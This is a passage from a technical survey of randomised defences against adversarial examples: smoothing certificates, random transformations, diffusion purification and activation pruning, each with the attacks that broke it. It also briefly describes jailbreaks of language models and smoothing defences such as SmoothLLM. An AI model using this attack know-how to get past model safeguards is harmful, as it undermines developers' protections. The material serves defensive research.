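Random Self-Ensemble averages a network's answers over many draws of Gaussian noise, but its designers could only test it against particular attacks. Randomised smoothing is a very similar system. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the label with the most votes. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers proved that no attack can change this label if it alters the image by less than a certain amount. The wider the winning margin, the larger this amount.

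### The first proof, from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed their proof from a theory about databases. Differential privacy describes how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's record. A randomised computation A has this property if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

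P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ eᵃ · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + b

for small numbers a and b. (The usual symbols are ε and δ, which already stand for the attacker's budget and the change to the image.) Adding enough noise to a computation gives it this property.

Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or just after the network's first layer, then averages the scores over many draws of the noise. Suppose the top label's average score is s₁ and the runner-up's is s₂. After any change to the image up to the size the noise was set for, the top label's score is still at least (s₁ − b)/eᵃ and the runner-up's is at most eᵃ·s₂ + b, where a and b are the privacy parameters. If the first bound is larger than the second, no such change can alter the label. Any further computation on a differentially private output is also differentially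 private, so the guarantee holds however large the rest of the network is.

Lecuyer and colleagues built the first defence with a proof that worked on ImageNet. They put a small noisy autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, in front of a finished classifier and then briefly trained the classifier to work with it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence classifies correctly with a proof covering every change up to a stated size. They reported certified accuracy of 60% on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes up to 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on each. This limit is tiny, allowing an attacker to move one colour value by 25 on the 0–255 scale, or many values by much less.

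The proof also understated how robust the system was. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces the later improvements. A second proof, based on Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions, gave larger guarantees that were still too small. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

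### The theorem

Let f be any classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every number in the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c )

Let pA be the probability of the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

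R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In practice, defenders assume the worst case, in which the runner-up class has all the remaining probability (pB = 1 − pA). This simplifies the radius to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, R is about 1.16. For the same noise and probabilities, Lecuyer and colleagues' condition gives at most about 0.28. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can change one colour value by its full range without affecting the label. But a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by 0.76/255. Moving every value by the usual 8/255 makes a change of length 12.2, more than ten times the radius.

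### Why it holds

Noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points centred on it, and the attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that f gives label A to a share pA of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that match this share, the proof finds the one that gives label A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

This worst classifier puts its wrong answers where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

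exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The region of wrong answers is therefore everything beyond a flat border at right angles to δ. For A to have a share pA of the original cloud, this border must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The centre of the shifted cloud is closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A's share of the shifted cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

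With two classes, A wins the vote as long as this is above one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). The reasoning is the same as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from.

R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because some classifier consistent with both values changes its answer just outside R. For a two-class linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to the border. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere even though the theorem certifies a radius close to zero, so a small certified radius is not evidence that an attack exists.

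A second proof, also from 2019, connects the result to the previous section's argument about slopes. Random Self-Ensemble's designers tried to show that noise limits how fast a network's loss can change. The second proof establishes a similar limit for the smoothed classifier. If p(x) is the share of votes for a label, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This holds for any network and doesn't require the noise to be small or the loss to be convex.

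### Certifying an image

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most common label as the guess A.
2. Classify a much larger number, 100,000, and count how many receive label A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from this count, using a standard method for proportions called Clopper–Pearson. The true pA is below the bound with probability at most 0.1%.
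4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses fresh samples because the defender chose the label using the first ones, and reusing them would bias the estimate upwards.

The number of samples strongly affects the radius. Suppose again that σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies receive label A. With 100,000 samples, the bound on pA is 0.989 and the radius is about 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. With only 100 samples, the bound falls to 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. Even if every sample agrees, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 samples or 3.8σ with 100,000.

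This makes certification slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, and the system labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. An attacker can exploit abstention, since a change just inside the certified radius may bring the vote so close to a tie that the system gives no answer.

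Certification is still slow, typically taking 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). Their method runs the network once and estimates the effect of the noise mathematically, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. It treats most of the network as linear around the image, an approximation they justify for small noise. The confidence bound then applies to samples from the approximation, not to the network's own predictions on noisy images, so the guarantee depends on how closely the two agree.

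### More noise, lower accuracy

A larger σ increases the radius for a given pA but makes the images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several radii. At radius 0, certified accuracy is clean accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
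| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear because a finite number of samples can certify only a limited radius. With σ = 0.25, for example, 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.95, even when the network classifies them all the same way. No row is best at every radius, so the defender must decide in advance what size of attack to prepare for. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

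These networks, like Random Self-Ensemble, were trained with the kind of noise added at test time. The theorem also applies to a network trained only on clean images, but pA is then low, so the radius is small or zero. Lin and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when networks were trained without noise.

One way to avoid this is to remove the noise before classifying the image. The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so f can be a denoising network followed by an ordinary classifier. In 2022, Carlini and others used as the denoiser a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly and returns images that differ somewhat from those the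 classifier was trained on. They therefore used steps like those of PGD to find noise that led to especially misleading denoised images, and trained the classifier on those images.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The 2022 column is for a classifier that trained on denoised images with ordinary random noise.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and others, 2019 | Denoising, 2022 | Denoising with worst-case training, 2025 |
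|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Some of the gain since 2019 comes from better classifiers rather than better smoothing. Hedayatnia and colleagues also certified only 100 ImageNet images, so differences of a few points from the 2022 method could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, where they certified 500 images and used the same size of classifier as Cohen and colleagues, accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22% to 46.6%. But at radius 0.25 they reached 69.6%, below the 74.9% of a 2019 method that adversarially trained the smoothed classifier.

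### Different noise for different pixels

Cohen and colleagues add the same amount of noise to every pixel, although a network may depend heavily on the centre of an image and hardly at all on the edges. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give each number in the image its own noise multiplier σᵢ. The proof carries over after dividing each part of the attacker's change by its multiplier, so that the label is safe whenever

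√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ) ≤ R

where R is the radius for ordinary noise with the same probabilities. The safe region is now a stretched ball, wide where there is much noise and narrow where there is little. An attacker can choose the narrowest direction, so the guaranteed radius is R times the smallest multiplier. Hong and colleagues also report a second measure that uses the geometric mean of the multipliers. It describes the volume of the safe region and, as they state, is not a formal guarantee.

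They tried three ways of choosing the multipliers. A fixed pattern with less noise in the centre raised accuracy at a given radius only slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10. A pattern learned for a whole dataset gave modest gains. The third method, in which a small network sets the noise for each image, reached much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 77% at a radius of 1.0 and 65% at 2.25, where the best earlier method in their comparison had 23%. On ImageNet it reached 43% at a radius of 3.0.

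These last figures are not a reliable measure of a usable defence's accuracy. The small network sets the noise using the clean image, and the proof keeps that noise fixed while the attacker alters the image. A deployed system would receive only the altered image and would have to set its noise from that. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that noise levels may vary from image to image as long as they are constant throughout the certified region. Hong and colleagues' proof assumes this constancy, but they do not constrain the small network to satisfy it. The small network also adds an offset to the image. It computes the offset from the clean image and is trained to improve classification, so the offset could carry information about the right label that the attacker, under the rules of the proof, cannot alter. Hong and colleagues correctly argue that a certificate is always about a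 particular clean input, but the defender must also be able to run the classifier without that input. The fixed and dataset-wide patterns do not have this problem, but their gains are much smaller.

### Guarantees for small changes to every pixel

The theorem bounds the ℓ2 length of the change, while most attacks in earlier sections limit the change to each pixel. A change of ε to each of d numbers has length ε·√d, so the per-pixel guarantee is R/√d. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, this guarantee is 5.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but 0.76/255 on a 224×224 image. To certify 8/255 on the larger image with this noise, the defender would need a pA corresponding to more than 24 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, and no feasible number of samples could establish a probability that close to 1.

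Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. A person can recognise a hummingbird in a noisy 224×224 picture but not in a 56×56 version with the same σ. Doubling an image's height and width lets the defender double σ, because averaging each block of four pixels brings the noise back to its original level. The radius doubles, but so does √d, so the guarantee against per-pixel changes stays the same.

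Even on CIFAR-10, a guarantee against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues' networks had a certified accuracy of 14% at a radius of 1.5, and less at larger radii. Adversarially trained networks of the time had about 47% accuracy at 8/255, but that figure covers only the attacks researchers had tried.

### The vote and the single answer

The proof applies to the vote over all possible noise, not to a single noisy answer. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a change of length 0.58 could lower the share of right answers to 88%. A change just short of 1.16 could lower it almost to 50%, in which case the vote would still be right but a single noisy answer would be wrong nearly half the time.

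Pinot and colleagues proved a bound for single answers. If the attacker may make an ℓ2 change of up to α, the error rate of a network with Gaussian noise on its input rises by at most

2Φ( α/(2σ) ) − 1

For α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the bound is 38 percentage points. It holds for any network and needs no sampling, but it limits only the average loss of accuracy over a dataset and does not guarantee any individual prediction. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues reported networks with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of length 0.5.

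A real system counts a limited number of votes, so it can occasionally return a different label from the ideal smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which keeps the chance of such an error at or below a level the defender sets. The noise must be fresh for each prediction, because an attacker who knew the 100 noise patterns in advance would face an ordinary fixed network, which the theorem does not cover.

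### Why hidden gradients play no part

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study showed that many defences had only made the attacker's gradients useless. A smoothing certificate cannot fail in this way, because the defender computes it by counting votes and never runs an attack. The theorem covers every change shorter than R, including any an attacker could find with exact gradients, full knowledge of the weights and σ, and unlimited computing time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the certificate as a function of the class probability pA alone, so two networks with the same pA at an image get the same radius there, even if one has smooth gradients and the other has none. The guarantee ends at R, and attackers who average gradients over the noise can find adversarial inputs beyond it, as a later section describes.

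### Random changes to text prompts

Researchers have also applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and combines the model's responses by vote. It works against jailbreaks that add a string of optimised characters, because changing a small percentage of that string often cuts the attack's success rate by more than a factor of ten. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for images. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, point out that it assumes an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, which is rarely true, and they replace this assumption with a failure probability estimated from data. Later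 methods keep the vote. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) repairs the disrupted prompts before the model answers, to keep the model helpful on harmless requests. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random subset of the prompt's words or word fragments in each copy and certifies how many of them an attacker could change without changing the verdict of safe or harmful. A smaller subset is more likely to miss everything the attacker changed, but it leaves less text for judging the request.

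## Random resizing, padding and other image transformations

Gaussian noise alters each pixel value separately. A defender can also alter the whole picture, for example by enlarging it slightly or shifting it a few pixels. A person would hardly notice, and a good network still recognises the object, but the attacker's change may stop working because it depends on exact pixel positions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, turned such transformations into a defence that needs no retraining.

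### Random resizing and padding

The defence adds two steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet network that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels:

1. Pick a whole number r from 299 to 330 at random, and resize the image to r × r.
2. Pad the resized image with zeros to 331 × 331, placing it at a random position inside the larger square.

An image of width r fits into the square at 331 − r + 1 horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. The smallest size therefore has 33² = 1,089 positions and the largest has 2² = 4. Adding up the positions for all sizes gives 33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528 patterns.

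Xie and colleagues tested random resizing and padding on four pretrained networks, one of them adversarially trained. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100%. The defence lowered it only to between 97.3% and 99.3%.

They considered three attackers. The first did not know about the defence and attacked the undefended network. The second knew about it but built every adversarial input for a single pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre. The third and strongest built each input against 21 fixed patterns together: five sizes from 299 to 331, each placed in the four corners and the centre, except the largest, which fills the square and so has only one position. This took so much computation that they used only 500 images.

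The table shows the accuracy of one of the networks, Inception-v3, with the defence switched on. DeepFool is an iterative attack that, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Both attacks reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

| Attack | Unaware attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2/255 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
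| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

One-step FGSM does more damage than either iterative attack in every column, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Part of the gap, however, has a harmless cause. The iterative attacks make changes only just large enough to work, which a small disturbance easily undoes, as with Gaussian noise, while FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget. The 96.9% therefore shows that minimal changes are fragile and is not a robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

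The number of patterns also mattered less than it seems. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues built Carlini–Wagner inputs for images of 330 pixels and enlarged them by one pixel before classification. Inception-v3 classified 97.8% of the images correctly, even though the test used only one pattern and no randomness. The defence worked because the attacker had prepared for the wrong pattern, and it weakened when the attacker prepared for 21 patterns.

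Xie and colleagues entered the defence in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where it scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second of 107. Their entry used the adversarially trained network with a narrower range of sizes, mirrored the image half the time, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. But every defence in the contest classified the same attacked images, so the score measures resistance to attackers who had not adapted to this defence.

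### Why a sample of patterns is enough

Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who prepares for all 12,528 patterns. They called this "computationally impossible" and added that such an attack might not converge.

An attack that used every pattern at every step would be slow but possible. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' certification runs, putting every pattern through an ImageNet network would take about 14 seconds. Computing gradients as well takes roughly three times as long, so 1,000 steps would take about half a day per image.

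An attacker has no reason to average the gradient over every resizing and padding pattern, because a random sample gives nearly the same result. The error of an average over k random patterns shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It depends on how much the gradients vary between patterns and hardly at all on how many patterns exist, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The attacker can also check the finished image by sampling. If the image fools the network on all of 300 fresh random patterns, the attacker can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of all patterns.

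The 21-pattern attack used the same sample of patterns throughout, and its images fitted those patterns too closely. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, Inception-v3's accuracy was 0.6% on the 21 patterns but 62.9% on random ones. Athalye and colleagues describe this as overfitting. EOT avoids it by drawing new patterns at every step.

Their EOT attack gave each of 1,000 ImageNet images a random target class and allowed a change of 0.031 per pixel value. It succeeded on every image, and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws, so lucky draws do not explain the result. They quote 32.8% as the lowest earlier figure, which matches the FGSM result in the table, although that attack had a slightly larger budget. Researchers later broke the defence without averaging (see the section on why the protection is partial).

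The same study broke a set of image transformations that Guo and others had proposed at the same conference. These included cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling them in again, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and others had reported over 60% accuracy for the best one, and thought it crucial that the attacker could not see the random choices. Athalye and colleagues again reduced accuracy to 0%, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression and colour reduction, and both methods together against pixel dropping and patch rebuilding.

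### The Barrage of Random Transforms

A defender can try using many kinds of transformation if an attacker can average over one. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines 25 individually weak transformations, including noise, zooming, colour shifts, JPEG compression and swirling part of the image. The defence, BaRT, picks up to ten of them at random for each image and applies them in random order, each with its own random strength. The number of ordered selections of k transformations out of n is n!/(n − k)! (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook). For ten out of 25, this is about 12 trillion, compared with the 12,528 patterns of resizing and padding.

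NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that each transformation failed completely when used alone. Combining them gave a ResNet-50 network 16% accuracy under attack with five transformations per image and 36% with ten. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 76% to 65%. The attack used PGD, averaged each gradient over 40 random draws, and replaced the transformations in the backward pass with small networks trained to imitate them. An adversarially trained network had 1.5% accuracy in the same comparison, and BaRT's advertised 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%.

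To check whether the attack was working properly, BaRT's designers measured how closely successive PGD steps agreed in direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.28 without transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that no single change to the image could survive so many transformations. But noisy gradients would produce the same pattern even if such a change existed. Two random directions in an image of this size would score about 0.002, so the gradients still carried some information that a better attack might use.

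Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found a stronger attack on BaRT. BaRT's designers could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy was 88.1%. PGD lowered it to 52.3% when the backward pass used networks trained to imitate the transformations, and to 36.5% when the backward pass ignored the transformations. Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and imitation networks only for the rest, lowered accuracy to 25.2%.

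The networks imitated the transformations poorly, partly because of their design. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move pixels much further. The networks had also trained on unaltered images, while in the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. Backpropagation multiplies the gradients of all the transformations, so one poor imitation can ruin the combined gradient.

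This left open whether a better choice of transformations would have resisted attack. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built the strongest version they could. They started from 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automatic search to set how often and how strongly to apply each. The table shows how this tuned defence performed under several attacks.

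| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their new attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, an evaluation that used only ordinary EOT would have measured more than 70% robust accuracy for a defence that has almost none. AutoAttack was even less effective, partly because it stops as soon as the network makes one mistake, which may be due to chance when the network is randomised.

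The new attack still averages over draws, but it makes the average less noisy. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the gradients. With the usual training loss, a draw that the network classifies correctly with high confidence contributes almost nothing, so a few draws dominate. Sitawarin and colleagues average the raw scores first and then increase the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the right-class score, which gives each draw similar weight. They also use momentum, which combines each step's gradient with earlier ones so that noise partly cancels, and they give more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these gradients are more similar from draw to draw. Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, the other two changes alone lowered it to 51%, and all three together lowered it to 6.3%.

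Adding adversarial training helped little, raising the defence's robust accuracy to 8.7% on Imagenette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% and 45.3% for ordinary networks with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The new attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy stops falling, but the researchers could run only 50 during training. The randomness that made the network harder to attack also made it harder to train for robustness. BaRT's own training, which fine-tunes the network on the defence's transformations, can also reduce the protection, as a later section explains.

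### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced hand-picked transformations with a diffusion model. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise η:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

A smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. An ordinary classifier labels the result. DiffPure uses the same components as smoothing with a denoiser, but it bases its prediction on a single cleaned image and has no guarantee.

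The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's change but weak enough to keep the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases. This result offers limited assurance because the defence stops adding noise while the distributions still differ, and an attacker can target the remaining difference.

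On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it had 40.93% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, a lead of about three points. It also did much better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on. Nie and colleagues listed as a major limitation that cleaning an image takes too long for real-time use.

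A version of DiffPure whose cleaning steps add no fresh noise had slightly higher clean accuracy but only 39.86% robust accuracy. So about 30 points of DiffPure's robust accuracy depended on that randomness, either because it protected the network or because the attack was poorly suited to handling it.

Much of the problem was the attack. DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times in a row, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep every intermediate result in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation, which in practice gives only an approximate gradient. Later attackers used checkpointing, which stores the image after each cleaning step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. This gives exact gradients if implemented correctly. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that AutoAttack succeeds less often than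 PGD with EOT against such defences, as Sitawarin and colleagues had found for random transformations. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure with full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per gradient, and reported 45.83% accuracy under attack.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the checkpointing code that other researchers had used. One was a rounding error that made the diffusion model run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. They corrected the errors and attacked DiffPure again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their results depend heavily on how many cleaned copies of each image the test uses. The classifiers in the table are not all the same size.

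| Test | An image counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one cleaned copy is classified correctly | 70.64% |
| Kassis and colleagues | one cleaned copy is classified correctly | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | the majority of ten copies is correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | all ten copies are correct | 17.19% |

The last row models an attacker who can submit the same image several times. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that testing a single draw understates this risk. The test is severe because it draws ten copies at every step of the attack and stops at the first error, so the attacker may get up to 1,000 tries over 100 steps. The majority vote is a fairer measure of a careful deployment, and DiffPure still scores well below the adversarially trained networks it had seemed to beat. On ImageNet, with a WideResNet-50-2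 classifier, DiffPure's accuracy also fell under the vote, from the original 44.39% to 29.69%, below the 39.25% that Nie and colleagues had listed for an adversarially trained network of that design.

The two groups of attackers disagree about EOT. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws blurs the gradient, and that an attack should concentrate on the draws that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt that attack with their corrected gradients and compared it with ordinary averaging. Under the majority vote, the two attacks differed by three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and the selective attack did clearly worse on another purifier. This suggests that wrong gradients had been a larger problem than averaging, at least for these defences.

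MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, builds its output from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the process. The original attack did not compute gradients through that guidance, so it had almost no gradient information to use, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies.

They then replaced the usual budget with a limit on how different the image looks according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. Their attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. These figures are not comparable with results at 8/255, and adversarial training did not stop the attack either. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on a DiffPure variant and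 also measured 0.0% accuracy, but reports that its own purifier was much more robust.

Removing the attacker's change is only part of what purification defences do. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws, and concluded that these defences mostly use randomness to avoid the effective attack directions and do little to remove the change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers often smooth the change into a consistent direction and rarely restore the original image. It also explains that attacks which treat the defence as if it did nothing work against JPEG compression but are much weaker against diffusion models, because diffusion models alter even clean images a good deal.

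Thorough tests still take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier lowered worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps, but it covered only 64 images and took two days on two A100 graphics processors. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients without using more memory as the number of cleaning steps grows. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) proposes a new purifier and tests it with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per gradient, because AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences.

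Even careful attacks may be too weak. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on web pages that AI agents view. Its attack computes gradients through every cleaning step and averages over the noise. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 points and a second one's by 15, so the shorter attack had stopped too early on the second. On ten pages, a perturbation budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any picture flat grey, still left accuracies of 30% and 35%. An agent might sometimes choose correctly on a grey page by luck, but otherwise the attack must have missed adversarial inputs.

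## Random pruning of activations

A defender can also randomise the network instead of the image. Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, sets randomly chosen activations to zero each time the network runs. It is more likely to keep large activations than small ones, which preserves most of the information needed to recognise the object. SAP can be added to a trained network without retraining, unlike the heavy noise used in Random Self-Ensemble.

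### How SAP prunes a layer

After each layer has computed its activations h₁, h₂ and so on, SAP does the following:

1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + …).
2. Draw r times from these probabilities, with replacement.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The formula in the last step follows from the second step. One draw misses activation j with probability 1 − pⱼ, so all r draws miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The table gives an example for a layer with four activations and four draws.

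| Activation | Probability per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 |

On average, 2.6 of the four activations survive. The survivors are much closer in size than the originals were, because the small ones are scaled up the most. An additional activation of 0.01 would survive about once in 250 runs and would then be scaled up to 2.5.

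The number of draws controls the strength of the defence. With many draws, nearly all activations survive and the network behaves as it did before, but reducing the number makes it more random and less accurate. Dhillon and colleagues got their best results with about as many draws as the layer has activations, as in the example.

### What the scaling preserves

Write q for an activation's chance of surviving. Its value after pruning is h/q with probability q and zero otherwise, so the average is

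q · (h/q) + (1 − q) · 0 = h

Each layer's expected output is therefore the same as without pruning. The next layer first computes weighted sums of these outputs. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so pruning doesn't change the expected values of these sums either. In a network made only of such sums, SAP would leave the expected final output unchanged.

But real networks apply a non-linear function after each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the first activation in the table from the second. Without pruning, it gets 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. In about 12% of runs, pruning removes the first activation but keeps the second, and the neuron outputs 3.95. In all other runs it outputs 0. Its average output is 0.48 instead of 0, even though its average input is still −1.

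ReLU is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this error can only raise a neuron's average output. The next layer then uses activations that are already wrong to compute its own survival probabilities. Averaging the final scores over many runs removes the randomness but not the resulting bias. Dhillon and colleagues nevertheless found that a pruned deep network performs similarly to the original if there are enough draws.

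SAP resembles dropout, a training method that removes each activation with the same probability, regardless of size. Engineers normally use dropout to stop a network from memorising its training images, and switch it off after training. To keep 2.6 of the four activations on average, dropout would have to remove each one in 36% of runs, whereas SAP removes the largest in only 13%. The variance summed over the four activations is therefore lower with SAP (9.9, compared with 16.8 for dropout), which is why a trained network tolerates SAP better.

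### The original tests

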